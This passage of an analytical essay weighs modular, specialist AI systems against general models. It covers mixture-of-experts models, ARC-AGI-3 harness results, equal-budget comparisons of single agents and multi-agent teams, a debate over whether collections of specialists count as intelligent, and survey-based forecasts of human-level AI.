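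Drexler's definition of a service always allowed one network to provide several services, so CAIS still describes how people use AI. But it predicted how developers would build AI less accurately than Shah's and Ngo's objections did.

Some supporters of modules reply that large models are themselves modular. *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence* presents the spread of mixture-of-experts designs as evidence that the industry is moving toward modules, and Drexler cited an early system of this kind. But the experts inside a modern language model are not services in Drexler's sense.

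A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each through a stack of layers. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores a set of sub-networks, the experts, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. For a token that arrives as the vector *x*, the output is

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*),

where the sum covers only the chosen experts, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight the router gives it. If a model has 40 such layers and uses two experts in each, every token involves 80 expert calculations, and a 500-token contract clause involves 40,000. None of these is "check the contract" or any other job a customer would recognise. An expert's output is a list of numbers that only the rest of the same network can use, so nobody can test the expert on a task, sell it separately or replace it with a competitor's.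 A service must do a known task, and by that standard an expert is closer to the brain lobe in Ngo's example.

Liao and colleagues, who favour systems of specialised agents, make a similar distinction between those systems and mixture-of-experts models. In a mixture-of-experts model, developers train the router and experts together, and routing happens within a single pass through the network. Agents have their own parameters and can take many steps, use tools and correct earlier work. Liao and colleagues still treat the success of mixture-of-experts models as support for specialisation, though it is equally good evidence for training the specialists together.

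### Skills added one at a time to a shared model

Foundation models made it less important to build a separate network for each task, but developers still add many abilities one by one. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, describes this work in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. Training on the public web gave language models broad knowledge, but progress became harder once developers had used nearly all of its open information. To improve a model in a particular area of healthcare or finance, researchers may now have to find or generate a lot of data about that area, remove low-quality text and duplicates, and paraphrase the rest.

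To teach a model a skill, such as using a web browser, developers build simulated environments for reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. In one environment, the task might be to make a spreadsheet of loan repayments, and the program would compare the cells with the correct values. The skill is a module only in a loose sense, because it is trained into a shared model and developers can't take it out again.

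In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, drew a pessimistic conclusion about the near future from the supply chain of companies building such environments. He argued that most of this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who called the process "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era", with experts now supplying worked examples instead of rules. Millidge took the need for so much of this work as a sign that the models still lacked the core of learning that an AGI must have.

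Patel's dilemma is too simple, because training a skill in advance can be worthwhile even for a model that could learn it later. If it costs $5 million to teach a model to use spreadsheets, and would otherwise cost each of a million users $20 while their copy learned, training it in advance saves $15 million. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company or even one day. A biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel argues that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody would build a new training process for each small part of each person's job. Drexler's design has the same problem with rarely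 needed services.

A comment below Patel's essay suggests a way round this. Thousands of copies of a model could collect data while they work, identify a skill they lack, build environments to teach it, and train an updated model. They might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person and still learn faster as a group. This would be Drexler's layer of services that build other services, but within a single developer's training process. The commenter adds that this approach would fail for skills the copies can't practise many times, such as winning a war.

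Ng takes a middle position. He rejects the idea that language models will lead to AGI within a few years, but expects piecemeal improvements to keep bringing rapid progress, helped by the fact that models generalise to a limited extent. The more they generalise, the fewer training environments developers need. If practice with spreadsheets also makes a model better at databases and accounting, developers need far fewer environments than there are skills.

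### Memory as a module

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, measures unusually clearly how much one added part can matter. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people had solved all 135 games when the test came out in March 2026, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

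The score depends on how efficiently a system plays. If the second-best of ten first-time human players needs *h* actions to complete a level and the system needs *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent. This standard is demanding. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

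In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* published results for OpenAI's new model with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's system for managing context, which kept the model's private reasoning between requests and condensed the conversation when it got too long. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. These are some of the results, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100.

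| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, and the higher-scoring run cost less. On the games Astra solved both ways, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

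In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely reason, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth as many output tokens.

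The two Astra results therefore show that a part outside the model, in this case a memory containing no knowledge of the games, can make a very large difference. In an earlier test with Duke University, which The Decoder also describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a hand-designed harness, then 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses designed for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

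Astra's score can't be split into 37 points from memory and 63 from the model, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and the Standard harness takes that away. Memory also can't replace a good model. GPT-5.6 Sol had both settings in OpenAI's test and still reached only 38.3 per cent, though that was on the public games, and ARC Prize tested Astra on a separate set. With the Standard harness, a better general model raised the score eightfold, from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is the fair comparison between the two models.

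The last row of the table is hard to explain. With reasoning switched off, there was presumably little private reasoning to keep, yet Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter and 35.2 without it. How the harness condensed the conversation may have mattered more than the retained reasoning, but ARC Prize's results do not separate the two. The games also provide little evidence about learning a job over several months. Their rules are fixed and their goals are closed, and ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

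In another test, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to solve mazes, then one for combat, one to predict the guards' patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. A general model was building narrow modules as it needed them, as Drexler wanted his service-building layer to do. But here the general model came first, and the modules were small programs it could discard after the game.

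The same benchmark gives some evidence about whether trained skills transfer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record, and ARC Prize credited better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests Anthropic may instead have trained the model on similar puzzles after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined its rules in a less familiar way. This pattern fits a skill that developers added for one type of puzzle. But Witness is only one private test, and its results can't show what Anthropic trained on.

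ARC Prize expects the best ideas from harnesses to move into the models themselves. This happened with chain-of-thought prompting, which began with users asking a model to work through a problem step by step and later became part of how developers train models. If this keeps happening, modules may often be temporary, useful until somebody works out how to train the same abilities into the model.

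### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Teams of agents often beat a single agent only because they use more computation. Four agents that each write 1,000 tokens have four times as much opportunity to find the answer as one agent that writes 1,000. A fair test of the design has to give the team and the single agent the same total computation.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *A* be the correct answer, *C* everything an agent has read, and *M* a message that it writes for a colleague using only *C*. Then

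I(*A*; *M*) ≤ I(*A*; *C*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of ten documents can leave out a date that turns out to matter, but can't contain evidence that wasn't in the documents. So if an agent makes perfect use of what it has read, and the total amount of reasoning is fixed, passing messages between agents can only lose information.

Real models use long documents imperfectly, so a team of agents may match or beat a single agent. For example, one agent reading 200 pages might find 70 per cent of the relevant facts. Four agents reading 50 pages each might find 95 per cent and pass on 90 per cent of those, which would give the final agent about 86 per cent of the total. Tran and Kiela predicted that teams would catch up with single agents in such conditions, or when the teams could use more computation.

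Tran and Kiela compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving them the same number of tokens for thinking. They used models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families and tested them on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, such as finding the birthplace of a film's director. The single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela concluded that unequal computation and differences in context explain many of the advantages earlier studies reported for teams.

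*PACE* (2026), a re-analysis of published comparisons, supports the same conclusion, with one exception. In one set of 107 comparisons with audited costs, teams won 42 per cent of the time against a single agent that answered once. They won only 25 per cent of the time against a single agent that answered repeatedly and took the most common answer, and scored 4.1 percentage points lower on average. This second comparison is biased against the teams because it uses the best score anyone recorded for the single agent. The exception is that debates between agents beat repeated answers by 1.3 points with a similar amount of computing, and a method that combines several agents' answers beat them by 2.7 points.

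Communication also uses up a team's token budget. Kim and colleagues, who found large gains from teams in financial analysis and large losses in Minecraft, gave each system an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A team of four would have 1,200 tokens per agent, and each agent would use some of those to read and answer messages. One kind of team needed 44.3 rounds of reasoning and response, 6.2 times as many as a single agent. Kim and colleagues estimate that in teams of more than three or four, each agent has too few tokens left for its own reasoning.

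Equal budgets are the right test of whether a design uses computation well, but customers may care about other things, such as speed. Four agents working in parallel can finish sooner, and a company with a deadline might pay four times as much for that. These experiments also mostly divide work between general models, often copies of the same one. They are good evidence that dividing work this way brings little benefit by itself, but they don't measure how much a team would gain from a member with an ability the general models lack.

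### Two recent arguments for specialists

Liao and colleagues claim that the advantage of specialised agents is a mathematical necessity. Their first step is what they call the Average Trap. If one set of parameters θ has to serve several tasks, and task *k* would ideally have the parameters θₖ*, the shared model's extra error is approximately

Σ (αₖ/2) (θ − θₖ*)ᵀ *H*ₖ (θ − θₖ*),

where αₖ is how often task *k* occurs and *H*ₖ measures how sharply its error rises as the parameters move away from the ideal. Take a model with a single parameter and two equally common tasks, with *H* = 1 for both. One task needs the parameter to be 0 and the other needs 10. The best compromise is 5, and the extra error is 0.25 × 25 + 0.25 × 25 = 12.5. Two specialists would have no extra error.

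However, a model with two parameters, and some way to tell which task it has been given, could store both 0 and 10. Large networks have billions of parameters and can usually tell tasks apart. The derivation excludes this solution by assuming that each task has one best setting nearby and that every move away from it worsens performance. In a network with more parameters than it needs, many changes don't affect a given task, so settings that suit one task can also suit another. Liao and colleagues assume in their next step that the model has more than enough parameters, which makes the trap much easier to escape.

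That step compares how fast each system learns. It assumes that *D* numbers describe every input, but that the inputs for any one task vary in only a few ways, so they lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions. A road, for example, crosses a two-dimensional map, but one number gives your position along it. Liao and colleagues find that with *N* training examples, the single model's error shrinks like *N*^(−1/*D*), while the error of *K* specialists with perfect routing shrinks like *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions of the most complicated task.

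If *D* is 100 and *d* is 10, halving the error takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as much data for the specialists and about 10³⁰ (2¹⁰⁰) times as much for the single model.

But in the derivation, only the specialists benefit from the roads. The single model has to learn the whole map, including fields where no input ever falls. Suppose surveyors measure the height of the ground at 1,000 points along a country's roads, and you estimate the height anywhere else on a road from the nearest measured point. One table of all 1,000 points works nearly as well as a separate table for each road, and the empty fields make no difference to either. A single model that learned this way would improve at about the same rate as the specialists, so they would lose their exponential advantage.

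The remaining question would be whether interference, when training on one task makes another worse, outweighs transfer, when it makes another better. Liao and colleagues' model allows for little transfer. When they estimate how much worse the results get when a task goes to the wrong agent, they assume that different tasks depend on entirely separate features of the input, or on features that overlap less and less as the number of agents grows. Law and accounting clearly share more than that. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent systems often fail in practice, but blame badly designed connections between the agents. They may be right, but their theory is hard to test unless it predicts which designs will work.

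In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have precise systems of concepts and rules. They propose writing down similar systems for other fields and using them to train small specialist models. For example, a medical database might record that drug A blocks an enzyme and that the enzyme breaks down drug B. A program can then generate a training question, "What happens to a patient who takes both drugs?", and its answer, "Drug B builds up." A small general model would divide work among the specialists and combine their findings. To evaluate a new medicine, it would send part of the work to a legal model and part to a biochemical one.

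Like Cyc, the plan relies on explicit statements of what a field knows, but Belova and colleagues use these statements to teach networks, which can then handle cases that nobody wrote down. The approach should work best where knowledge is already orderly. It should work less well for skills such as inferring what colleagues want from half-finished remarks, where there is much less to write down. Better training problems would also improve a large general model, so this part of the argument supports better data more than it supports separate specialists.

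Belova and colleagues' case for separation depends more on energy use. They say a society of specialists would use orders of magnitude less energy per question, because only the relevant small models would run. Suppose the orchestrator and two specialists have 8 billion parameters each and all write answers of the same length. Together they use 24 billion parameters per token of the answer, about 98 per cent fewer than a general model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every token, but only 40 per cent fewer than a mixture-of-experts model that uses 40 billion. The specialists would still have the advantage of fitting on a phone, and a company could replace its tax specialist after a change in the law without retraining anything else.

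Belova and colleagues conclude that if such a society beat the large general models in every field, nobody would need a single model that does everything. Their argument requires the orchestrator to handle questions that fall between fields, a problem Ngo raised in 2019, but they don't need to show that specialists are the only route to general ability.

Safety is another reason to use separate parts, even if they are less efficient. *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence* cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Earlier versions had independent switches that could stop the beam. The designers removed them and relied on one software system to run the machine and keep it safe, so when the software failed, nothing else could stop the beam. For the same reason, a bank that lets a general model make payments might want a second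 model, from another company and with different training, to approve them, even if the first model is better at both jobs.

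## Whether a large collection of specialists would count as intelligent

Even if engineers built a collection of specialists that beat people at thousands of tasks, some researchers would deny that it was intelligent. The dispute is partly about what "intelligent" means, but it also affects how we should expect the collection to handle a task nobody prepared it for.

### More with less

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes capability, or success at particular tasks, from intelligence, which it describes as a general capacity to learn and to solve problems quickly and efficiently. An intelligent system does "more with less" by explaining more and more with a few basic ideas, while a system that needs another idea for every new problem can only do "more with more".

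For example, a table of every product of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries. The method for long multiplication fits on half a page and gives the same answers, so it is a compressed version of the table. Nobody could tell the two apart by their answers until someone asked for the product of two four-digit numbers, which the method can work out but the table doesn't include.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that intelligence requires more than a collection of short, efficient methods. A pocket calculator contains such methods, but it can't identify what two of them have in common or modify one to do a new job. People do this by analogy. Under the inverse-square law, someone who moves twice as far from a lamp gets a quarter of the light, and the same rule describes gravity, electric forces and sound. A physicist who understands it in one field can apply it to the others with little change.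 A gifted mathematician, they write, is "not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators", and usually isn't very good at calculating. They expect language models to exceed people at many tasks, much as calculators did at arithmetic, without being intelligent.

Krakauer and colleagues also point to how quickly people learn from words. Monkeys and people can both learn two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols by trial and error, and neurons in the hippocampus come to represent which set currently applies. A person who hears an explanation can reach the same arrangement of neural activity in minutes. The researchers wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated anything like this in a language model.

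Their standard is hard to apply because it depends on whether a network uses compact ideas internally, and they don't accept good test results as proof of that. Researchers can disagree about this even for a small network. For example, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello seemed to have formed a compact internal model of the board, but another study concluded that this model was a large collection of rules of thumb.

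### Kilov's reply

Kilov (2026) argues in *Emergence is Overrated* that this standard would exclude most human thinking. As he describes it, Krakauer and colleagues require intelligent systems to solve a wide range of problems with compact ideas that carry over by analogy. He argues that people find such analogies difficult and rarely use them unprompted. In his account, experts mostly rely on large stores of specialised patterns, which often fail outside their specialism and sometimes within it, and even creative breakthroughs owe a lot to trying many ideas and keeping the few that work. Because we call people intelligent anyway, he concludes that consistency requires us to say the same of a machine that works in the same way.

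Kilov calls a machine made of many separate specialised systems, or modules, an "archipelago of experts". It might have millions of modules, such as one for diagnosing retinal diseases and another for reading legal documents, with no principles or internal representations uniting them. He thinks such a machine would be generally intelligent, and that AGI may already be arriving as developers accumulate narrow abilities.

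Kilov quotes the remark about calculators in the plural and applies it to language models, although Krakauer and colleagues were describing mathematicians. His reading is still fair, since they also wrote that there is little reason to expect language models to be intelligent. Kilov grants that the inverse-square law is a real case of the intelligence they admire, but argues that such cases are too rare to define intelligence by.

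### How well people use analogies

Kilov's best-known evidence for the second step comes from Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). They asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before trying the problem, many of the students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive together.

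| Experiment | Story, with a hint to use it | Story, no hint | No relevant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 of 10 | not tested | 0 of 10 |
| II | 76% | not tested | 8% |
| IV | 11 of 12 | 3 of 15 | not tested |
| V | 76% | 41% and 35% | 10% |

The two figures without a hint in Experiment V are for students who read the story before seeing the problem and students who read it after starting work on the problem. The 76 per cent is the share of the two groups combined that had found the answer by the end, after a hint. In Experiment I, an experimenter also prompted students who got stuck.

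Kilov compares the 3 of 15 students who succeeded without a hint in Experiment IV with the 100 and 76 per cent from the first two experiments, but Experiment IV's own hint group is a fairer comparison. Students in both groups had memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones. When told that one of the stories might help, but not which one, 11 of 12 students found the answer. Without the hint, perhaps only one student made the connection, because two of the three who succeeded gave partial answers and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment and again found that a hint helped significantly (*Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*).

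The results support Kilov's claim that people often fail to notice a useful analogy. In modular terms, the students had the right module but didn't send the problem to it. Once they looked for the analogy, they could use it well. In Experiment II, one short story about a battle raised success on a medical problem from 8 to 76 per cent. Holyoak, Junn and Billman (1984) found in *Development of Analogical Problem-Solving Skill* that even preschoolers could solve a problem by analogy with a story when the match was simple and the tools involved were similar.

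Noticing also seems to depend on how people approach a problem. In *Converging on a new role for analogy in problem solving and retrieval*, Kurtz and Loewenstein found that comparing two unsolved problems with the same underlying structure made people better at using a similar case they had studied earlier.

Applying an analogy is harder when the solution has several steps. In *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, Novick and Holyoak (1991) taught students a procedure using a problem about planting a garden, then asked them to find the size of a marching band. The band has between 45 and 200 members. Rows of 12, 8 or 3 leave one musician over, and rows of 5 leave none. The smallest number divisible by 12, 8 and 3 is 24, so the size must be one more than a multiple of 24, which leaves 49, 73, 97, 121, 145, 169 and 193. Only 145 is divisible by 5.

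Without a hint, 19 per cent of students used the procedure successfully. The share rose to 35 per cent when Novick and Holyoak told students to use the garden problem, 37 per cent when the researchers also explained how the situations matched, and 50 per cent when they said exactly which numbers matched. In a second experiment, with less time per problem, 68 per cent of students who knew which numbers matched succeeded on at least one of two problems. Kilov cites the 50 and 68 per cent figures as surprisingly low.

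These figures count uses of the procedure, but students could also find the answer in other ways, such as checking multiples of 12. In the first experiment, about 60 per cent solved the band problem by some method, and the hints did not reliably change that share. Among the students who knew which numbers matched, another 40 per cent used part of the procedure. So the 50 per cent measures success at one kind of transfer after a single lesson.

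Novick and Holyoak describe a stronger example of transfer, found by Bassok and Holyoak (1989). Students who had learned certain formulas in algebra used them on 72 per cent of matching physics problems, while students without the algebra training never did. Both groups got about the same number of answers right, because the untrained students had other methods.

Novick and Holyoak's other results give some support to each side. After the band problem, they asked students to describe what the two solutions had in common, and later gave them a harder problem about seashells. Of the students who gave a good general description, 77 per cent at least partly transferred the procedure to the new problem, compared with 20 per cent of those who gave a poor one. The link remained after Novick and Holyoak allowed for scores in a standard mathematics test. We would expect this if compact ideas help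 people solve new problems, as Krakauer and colleagues think.

On the other hand, mathematics scores predicted who would transfer the procedure, while scores on a test of general skill with analogies did not. This fits Kilov's argument that analogy depends on knowledge of the subject. However, the students averaged nearly 45 out of 50 on the analogy test, so it may have been too easy to distinguish the best students from the good ones.

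### How narrow experts are

Kilov's third step depends on studies of professionals. In one he cites, surgeons' scores on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery didn't correlate with their years of practice or the number of keyhole operations they had done. Only earlier experience with the same simulator predicted their scores. Radiologists spend their careers searching images for small abnormalities, but were no better than other people at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo* pictures. Neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart conditions.

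The simulator result is weaker than it looks, because in another study Kilov cites, simulator scores were poor predictors of performance on patients. If the simulator is a bad measure of surgery, there is no particular reason to expect good surgeons to do well on it. Kilov also points out that John Krakauer, one of the authors he is answering, has argued against drawing a sharp line between practical skill and factual knowledge, which counters the possible objection that surgery is a manual skill and so irrelevant to intelligence.

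Chess players provide better evidence that expertise can fail within a specialism. Experts remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Experts playing blindfold lost track of the pieces when the moves were random. In another experiment, players solved four puzzles that shared a pattern, then got a fifth that the pattern could solve but that had a better solution. The experts reused the pattern, while less experienced players found the better solution. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices with arbitrary changes to the rules, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices with a new tax law.

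The memory result is less of a problem for Krakauer and colleagues than Kilov suggests. An expert who remembers 25 pieces as five familiar groups has compressed the position. A random position has few regularities to compress, so nobody could remember it in a form much shorter than a list of pieces. The puzzles and the tax law are a bigger problem, because the compact idea was available and experience made people slower to use it.

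Kilov thinks experts appear flexible because they have seen so many situations that few are new to them. He also explains why this specialisation should increase with skill. Magnus Carlsen could beat Kilov with any opening, but far fewer openings would work against another grandmaster. As a task becomes more demanding, fewer responses are good enough, so specialised methods have to replace general ones. This is a good reason to expect the best performance from specialised skills, whether they are in one network or many, but it leaves open how a system gets those skills.

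Kilov's chess example from 1998 doesn't fit his account as well. Garry Kasparov beat an opponent 4–0, then a month later could only draw 3–3 when both had computers to help. Kilov concludes that Kasparov's superiority came mainly from recognising patterns and calculating quickly. But Kasparov said that the computer had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics, and working out what follows from a move is different from retrieving a stored pattern. Six games are also too few to separate the sources of his skill.

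For the fourth step, Kilov relies on research suggesting that each piece of work a creative person produces has roughly the same chance of success, so people who produce more have more hits. Some scientists will then make several great discoveries by luck. He compares them to people who get 15 or more heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin, and says about ten people in ten thousand would. The correct number is about 207, because the chance is 21,700/2²⁰, or roughly 2 per cent. The mistake doesn't hurt his argument, because if lucky streaks are more common, there is less need for special talent to explain them.

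A discovery's usefulness doesn't depend on whether it was found by luck, though. Even if physicists had found the inverse-square law by trying formulas at random, it would still be one short rule that covers several fields, and students could still learn it in an afternoon without repeating the search.

### Competence and the capacity to learn

Most of these experiments test whether skill at one task gives people an advantage at another. When it doesn't, they usually do about as well as anyone else. The radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo, but they understood the request and could look for him. A module that had only learned to read X-rays couldn't attempt the task, and a system of isolated modules lacks the ordinary ability that people have outside their specialties.

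Drexler distinguishes competence at a task from the ability to learn new ones. François Chollet of ARC Prize defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. In his view, high skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data.

Suppose two systems sort insurance claims with 95 per cent accuracy, but one learned from 50 claims and the other from 5 million. They are equally competent, and an insurer might be happy with either. If the insurer then starts to cover delivery drones and has only 50 drone claims after a month, only the first system is likely to be much use for sorting them.

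Kilov's evidence is nearly all about competence. It shows that human expertise can be narrow, so to be consistent we must call an equally narrow machine an expert. But we call a surgeon intelligent partly for her skill at one operation and partly because she could have trained as an accountant instead, and still could if surgeons were no longer needed. Kilov infers that people are narrow from the fact that the skills they end up with are narrow, and his evidence doesn't support that inference.

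Kilov could reply that people only seem to learn from little data. Someone who picks up bookkeeping in a few weeks can already read, count and understand what a debt is, after twenty years of experience. This is reasonable, and it is why Chollet's definition takes account of what a system already knows. But reading, counting and understanding debts also help people become surgeons, shopkeepers and lawyers. If so much of what people know is useful in so many trades, their skills aren't isolated. To explain human learning this way, Kilov would have to give up the isolation that distinguishes his archipelago from an ordinary general intelligence.

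Large language models also don't fit Kilov's picture well. He treats them as assemblages of specialised patterns, but a single network stores those patterns and can use many of them together. A model that works out the rules of unfamiliar games, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, has at least some capacity to learn, even if its weights don't change. Krakauer and colleagues would want to examine how it did so before calling it intelligent. If AGI means matching people at cognitive tasks, a system only has to do the tasks, however untidy its methods. Those tasks include learning an unfamiliar job, so a collection of specialists that can't learn doesn't meet the definition, no matter how many specialists it has.

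### Who adds the next module

A collection of specialists that depends on its developers for every new module might still seem general, since people also depend on teachers. But people need less help. A teacher can explain a new tax rule to an accountant in ten minutes, and the accountant works out what it means for each client. A developer who adds a module may have to define the task, collect the data, train a network and test it. If the developer does nearly all of the learning, the general intelligence belongs to the developer and the collection together.

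Without new modules, even a very competent system would become less useful. Suppose its modules cover 99 per cent of the tasks people do today, and each year 10 per cent of tasks change so much that the old module fails. After five years the system covers 0.99 × 0.9⁵, or about 58 per cent. If something replaces each failed module within a month, only about 0.8 per cent of tasks lack a working module at any time because of these changes. The second system keeps nearly all of its coverage, mainly because of whatever builds the replacements.

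Drexler's services that build other services are meant to do this work. Such a builder would answer the objection if it could start from what a new employee gets, such as a few examples, a rough explanation and the chance to ask questions. The finished modules could be narrow, as a surgeon's skills are, and it wouldn't matter. Kilov would be right about the islands, but the builder would have the capacity that Krakauer and colleagues care about.

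We could test for this capacity by measuring how much data each new module needs. Suppose the first needs 10,000 examples. If the builder reuses nothing from earlier tasks, the thousandth also needs 10,000, and the system is doing "more with more". If the requirement halves each time the number of modules grows tenfold, the thousandth needs only 1,250, so the builder must be reusing something. Researchers could detect this without settling what a compact idea looks like inside a network.

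A falling requirement for examples would matter most for tasks that have few of them. A builder that always needs 10,000 examples can produce a module for reading X-rays, because hospitals have millions, but not one for a job that a single person does at a single company, where there may be only thirty examples, half of them out of date.

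## Estimating the date from the fraction of the way covered

If AI gains abilities at a steady pace, we can estimate when it will reach human level in the same way as a walker who has covered 3 of 12 miles in an hour and expects to arrive three hours later. When a field has covered a fraction *f* of the way in *T* years, the whole journey takes *T*/*f* years at that pace, so

years left = *T* × (1 − *f*) / *f*.

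A field that has covered 5 per cent of the way in 20 years has 20 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 380 years to go at the same pace. At 10 per cent it has 180 years, and at 20 per cent it has 80. The method suits the view that progress comes from many small steps, and Robin Hanson, who holds that view, has used the method to argue that human-level AI is at least a century away. But when the fraction covered is small, the result depends on differences that nobody can judge reliably. For example, an expert may be unsure whether the figure is 3 or 7 per cent, which would mean about 650 or 270 years to go.

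### Hanson's informal survey

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most was of a program that described short videos in sentences. Judges rated 27 per cent of its sentences as true and only 8 per cent as describing something important in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his field had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human level in 20 years, without noticeable acceleration. A few others who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

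Over the next five years he asked experts he met at conferences and talks the same question. He wanted them to judge each field as people had understood it 20 years earlier, because a field will always seem to have come far if people redefine it around its successes. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers, and the last column here shows the formula's result for each.

| Field | Expert and year | Covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left |
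|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | steady | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | steady | 180 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | under 1% | not given | over 1,980 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | not given | 80 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
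| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | slower | 380 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | slower | 180 |
| No particular field | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | not given | 380 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | faster | 380 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | faster | 180 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | faster | 380 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | not given | over 3,980 |

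Two experts also commented on constraint satisfaction, finding a solution that meets a set of conditions, such as a timetable without clashes. Boi Faltings said in 2013 that machines were already better than people at it 20 years earlier. Kautz said in 2016 that machines had been at human level 20 years earlier and had since passed it.

Four people saw progress getting faster, two saw it slowing down and three saw no change, counting the conference group as one person. All three reports of no change date from 2012. The four who saw acceleration answered between 2014 and 2016, and three of them said it had begun only within the last five years, which roughly matches the start of the boom in neural networks.

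AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) calculates from the median answer that human-level AI is 372 years away from 2020, in 2392. This matches a 5 per cent answer given in 2012, which leaves 380 years from that date. The calculation assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. AGI would also require the slowest fields to reach human level, and the formula gives thousands of years for some of them.

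The sample was also small and haphazard. In a 2016 review of such surveys, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy described the respondents as people Hanson "happened to ask".

### Why a larger survey gave 2052

For its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the way to human level the area had covered in that time. The 107 usable answers implied a median date of 2056 for reaching human level. Answers about machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied 2052, and answers about narrower areas implied 2064. We would expect the reverse, because machine learning as a whole should reach human level only after its parts do.

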